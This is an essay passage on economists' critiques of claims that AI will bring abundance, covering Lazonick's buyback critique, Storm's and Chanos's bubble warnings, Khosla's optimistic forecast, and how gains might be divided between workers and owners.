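If the largest AI spenders stopped buying back shares and built data centers instead, Lazonick could no longer accuse them of refusing to invest. He could still say they were investing in the wrong things, because his theory requires companies to develop their employees as well as their equipment, and building data centers doesn't train employees. Shareholders may also support data centers that they expect to raise the share price, so a fall in buybacks would not show that a company had abandoned the doctrine of maximizing shareholder value. Storm's separate argument that the boom is a bubble would be little comfort to workers either.

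### Two other ways to reject inevitability

Other economists also deny that AI's effects are fixed, but they would start with different remedies. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want to steer the technology toward expanding what workers can do. In an Economic Policy Institute report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame excess employer power and argue that talk of technology diverts attention from it. They say the best "AI policy" is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

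A call center might choose between an AI system that answers customers and replaces half the staff and one that helps the staff solve harder problems. Acemoglu and colleagues would try to make sure the second system exists and is good enough to compete. Bivens and Zipperer would give the staff enough power to make the first one costly to impose. Lazonick would change who runs the company and what they gain from choosing the first.

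His 2026 paper proposes banning open-market buybacks, no longer rewarding executives for raising the share price, putting representatives of workers and the public on boards, changing the tax system to match, and coordinating corporate investment with government agencies and households. The ban is the best known of these proposals and probably the weakest on its own. In the earlier example, the company could pay the $200 as a dividend of $2 a share. Earnings per share would stay at $1.00, so the executive would miss the bonus, but the workers would still get nothing. Seats on the board would give workers a say in where the $200 goes, and Garbellini's proposals for Italian unions have the same aim.

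The proposals also depend on each other. Steering AI toward workers' skills achieves little if the companies buying it want to cut jobs, and a worker on the board can't choose a better system if nobody has built one. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) accordingly lists "steers" as one of four kinds of policy, beside brakes, buffers and shifts. Bargaining power has the advantage that nobody has to predict what AI will do. A contract that guarantees retraining would protect the call-center staff whichever system the company bought.

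## Does the criticism depend on AI failing to deliver?

Parramore's criticism mostly doesn't depend on AI failing to deliver. Someone can reject the abundance claim because they doubt that AI will work as promised, or because they expect it to work but think its owners will keep the gains. Parramore's articles mainly express doubt that the gains will be shared. The line introducing the 2023 Lazonick interview on the Institute for New Economic Thinking site begins "New technologies are not the problem". Lazonick told Parramore that AI can take over routine intellectual work and could speed up drug research, but he doubted that companies would use it to benefit their workers. In Part 1, three years later, Parramore writes that AI is about to put "the whole ugly system on steroids", which implies that she expects the technology to work.

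Some critics on the left dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps Big Tech. Leigh Phillips argues against them in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Parramore's argument in Part 1 doesn't depend on AI being overhyped, because a more capable AI would give employers more gains to keep.

### What the industry promises

In early 2024 Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an article called "How AI Will Usher in an Era of Abundance". John Cassidy writes in *The New Yorker* that others in Silicon Valley have used the word "abundance" loosely ever since. Elon Musk put "sustainable abundance" into a Tesla mission statement, then replaced "sustainable" with "amazing" because it was "more joyful".

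Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, gives the reasoning in Khosla Ventures' *AI*, an essay on whether the technology leads to dystopia or utopia. He expects AI to multiply human expertise as engines multiplied muscle power. In his account, almost everything would become much cheaper once machines could do the work of doctors, lawyers, engineers and warehouse staff. Most jobs would eventually disappear, but the economy would produce so much that the government could guarantee everyone a better minimum standard of living than today's. Khosla suggests that annual growth might rise from 2% to 5%. Over 25 years, that would make the economy about 3.4 times its present size instead of 1.6 times, and some of the extra could go into "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund.

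Khosla doesn't think this will happen by itself. He accepts that without strong policy "a small elite" could thrive while everyone else faces instability, and he expects a few companies to make most of the money. He and Parramore therefore agree that politics decides who gains. Khosla is confident that voters will demand redistribution, because capitalism in the West exists "by permission of democracy". He is also reassured that technology executives depend on their users, customers, boards and shareholders. He doesn't list employees, and according to Lazonick, executives' attention to shareholders keeps the gains from workers.

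### Parramore and the short seller

Parramore has written little about whether generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, is overhyped. In Part 1 she calls the stock market a casino and the dot-com peak "bubblicious", but doesn't apply either description to today's AI companies. She comes closest in two interviews with Jim Chanos, an investor who bets that share prices will fall and who exposed the fraud at Enron.

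The first, in November 2023, was mostly about cryptocurrency. In *The Crypto Ecosystem Is Well-Suited for the Dark Side of Finance*, Parramore asked Chanos about AI's winners and losers and about ChatGPT's errors and biases. He answered that for now ChatGPT was "only as good as the input". He had seen the same weakness in trading programs that read company announcements and pick up any lies in them. But he was sure ChatGPT would improve, and he thought nobody knew how AI would play out over five or ten years.

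In *Jim Chanos on Crypto, AI, and Casino Capitalism* (2025), Parramore asked whether some of the headlines about AI were overblown. Chanos again declined to predict, though he said AI was getting better all the time. He was more skeptical about economic growth, noting that the American economy grew about as fast from 1997 to 2007, as the internet spread, as in the previous decade. In 2023 he had made the stronger claim that global growth was lower in 1999–2009 than in 1989–1999, but the later decade includes the financial crisis. Even the 2025 comparison can't show how fast the economy would have grown without the internet, and Chanos himself pointed out that productivity rose somewhat while population growth slowed.

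His main worry was about the companies buying AI chips. A chipmaker counts a sale as revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and writes them off over six years, it records a cost of $10 billion this year. If it assumed the chips would be obsolete in two years, it would record $30 billion, so the longer schedule adds $20 billion to this year's profit. When buyers stop ordering, the chipmaker loses the revenue immediately, and the buyers still have old chips to write off.

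Chanos recalled that American corporate earnings fell 40% between 2000 and 2002, when companies stopped spending on telecom networks. He put spending on AI at $500 billion a year and asked whether companies could raise that to $1 trillion without seeing a return. His doubt is about investors' profits, and a technology can be useful even if its investors lose money. The internet ran on the fiber-optic cable of the late 1990s, although telecom companies lost large sums on it.

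### Storm's stronger doubt

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology who writes for INET, goes much further than Chanos. Parramore mentions him in Part 1 only as one of the colleagues who charted the labor share, and his views on AI shouldn't be credited to her.

Storm argued in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (September 2025) that generative AI had peaked. He was referring to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. He thought "scaling", or adding more chips and data centers, was bringing ever smaller improvements and would never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. His evidence included the disappointing release of GPT-5 and an MIT study in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed. He also cited an Apple paper in which leading models failed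 at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, even when the researchers supplied the method.

Storm made an exception for specialized tools in fields such as protein science. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, extended the exception to writing code and examined the industry's plan to spend more than $5 trillion on data centers from 2026 to 2030. He concluded that this spending could not pay off, because customers would not pay enough, Chinese competition would push prices down, and the cost of running the models was rising faster than revenue. AI companies would have to borrow heavily to buy chips that might be obsolete within two or three years. He also expected shortages of workers, materials and grid connections to stretch construction time for a large data center from two years to perhaps seven or more.

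How much the equipment must earn depends heavily on how long it lasts. If $5 trillion of equipment lasted ten years, its owners would need $500 billion a year after running costs to get their money back, but they would need $2 trillion a year if it lasted two and a half years. Buildings and power lines outlast chips, so the real figure is probably in between.

Storm's evidence that share prices were too high is the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which compares prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years. It passed 40 in November 2025. The ratio had exceeded 30 in only five earlier periods since 1871, and prices fell by at least 20% after each. After the dot-com peak, the S&P 500 lost 49%. But the ratio had been above 30 since December 2023, so it is a poor way to predict when prices will fall.

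A crash would also hurt people whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. Parramore notes in Part 1 that in the 1990s American companies moved millions of workers from traditional pensions into 401(k) plans, which put their retirement savings in the stock market. Storm reports that seven technology companies made up about 37% of the S&P 500 in October 2025. At that share, a worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has about $37,000 in those companies and would lose about $18,500 if their shares fell by half.

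### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Storm was wrong that generative AI had peaked. In July 2025, two months before his first paper, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was about 5%. By late 2026 the best models scored many times higher. This improvement is hard to reconcile with Storm's view that language models only imitate reasoning. His exception for specialized tools also looks doubtful, since general-purpose models write code too.

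Higher scores don't show whether scaling leads to AGI, which Storm rightly calls an ill-defined notion. They also don't refute his complaint that the models make things up, because mathematics problems with definite answers are easier to check than most office work. In a later paper, he still calls these errors a structural property of language models that scaling can't fix. But errors won't necessarily protect workers. In Lazonick's example of the press-release writer, the company keeps someone to check the facts and may not need the writer.

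Storm could still turn out to be right about the investment. OpenAI's last funding round valued it at around $750 billion, but by July 2026 it had postponed a stock-market listing that it hoped would value it at $1 trillion or more, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The blog also describes a risk similar to the one Chanos saw in chip sales. Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and others have counted the rising value of their investments as income, so they would have to report losses if OpenAI had to sell new shares at a lower price.

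In October Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) reported that major investors were moving money to protect themselves from a crash. After the November midterms, American markets lost $3.2 trillion in one day. The Daily News' *Silicon Valley is losing its political power* (2026) attributed the loss to fears about AI spending, debt and local resistance to data centers, which the Democratic victory had intensified.

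All this shows that investors are nervous, but accounts showing that the data centers lose money would be stronger evidence. Investors might also be right to doubt the companies while the technology keeps improving. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a response to that outcome.

It is less clear that AI has made the whole economy more productive. In 2025 Storm called the AI industry the main source of American growth, but the growth he described came from companies' spending on data centers, not from using AI. Large productivity gains in one workplace can also mean only small gains nationally. If the workers who produce 5% of national output all became 15% more productive, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found customer-support agents did, total output would rise by only 0.75%. Khosla's 5% growth would require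 improvements like that across most of the economy every year.

### What happens to workers if AI succeeds

If those improvements arrive, Storm's objection fails. Parramore's still holds because, as the Economic Policy Institute wrote in its May 2026 notes, technology tends to determine how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who benefits from that growth.

The more AI produces, the more there is for workers and owners to argue over. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. If AI disappoints and raises output to 102, there is only 2 more to divide, compared with 50 more if it raises output to 150. With output at 150, workers would still get 60 if their share fell to 40%, and any higher share would leave them better off. At 30% they would get 45, a quarter less than before. Very capable AI makes such a steep fall more likely, because people have little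 power to refuse a bad offer when a machine can do their work.

Storm himself gives examples of AI that harms people when it works. Landlords use it to charge the highest rents they can, and health insurers use it to deny patients necessary care.

Defenders of the abundance claim have a good reply, which is that what matters to workers is how much their pay will buy. If pay falls by 10% and prices fall by 30%, workers can buy 29% more (0.9/0.7), even if their share of national income has shrunk. Khosla hopes for free AI doctors and tutors, which would most help people who can't afford either now.

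How much lower prices help depends on what gets cheaper. AI can probably lower the price of legal advice sooner than it can lower rents, because it can't create more land in a crowded city. If a household spends 35% of its income on rent, and everything else becomes 30% cheaper while the rent stays the same, it needs 80.5% of its old income to live as before. It is worse off if its pay falls by more than 19.5%. AI lowers prices only if companies pass their savings on to customers, which they are more likely to do if Yves Smith was right that new competitors can enter easily.

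Low prices are also little use to someone who has lost a job and has no income, which is why Khosla's plan includes redistribution. And they don't stop employers from mistreating the people who still have jobs, for example by timing their bathroom breaks. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* defines economic dignity partly as the right to work with respect and without domination.

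Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law, and making corporations responsible to more than their majority shareholders. The last is close to what Lazonick wants. Khosla allows 25 years for the legislation that would spread the wealth, but workers have reason to want it sooner, because a strike costs an employer less once machines can do the strikers' jobs.
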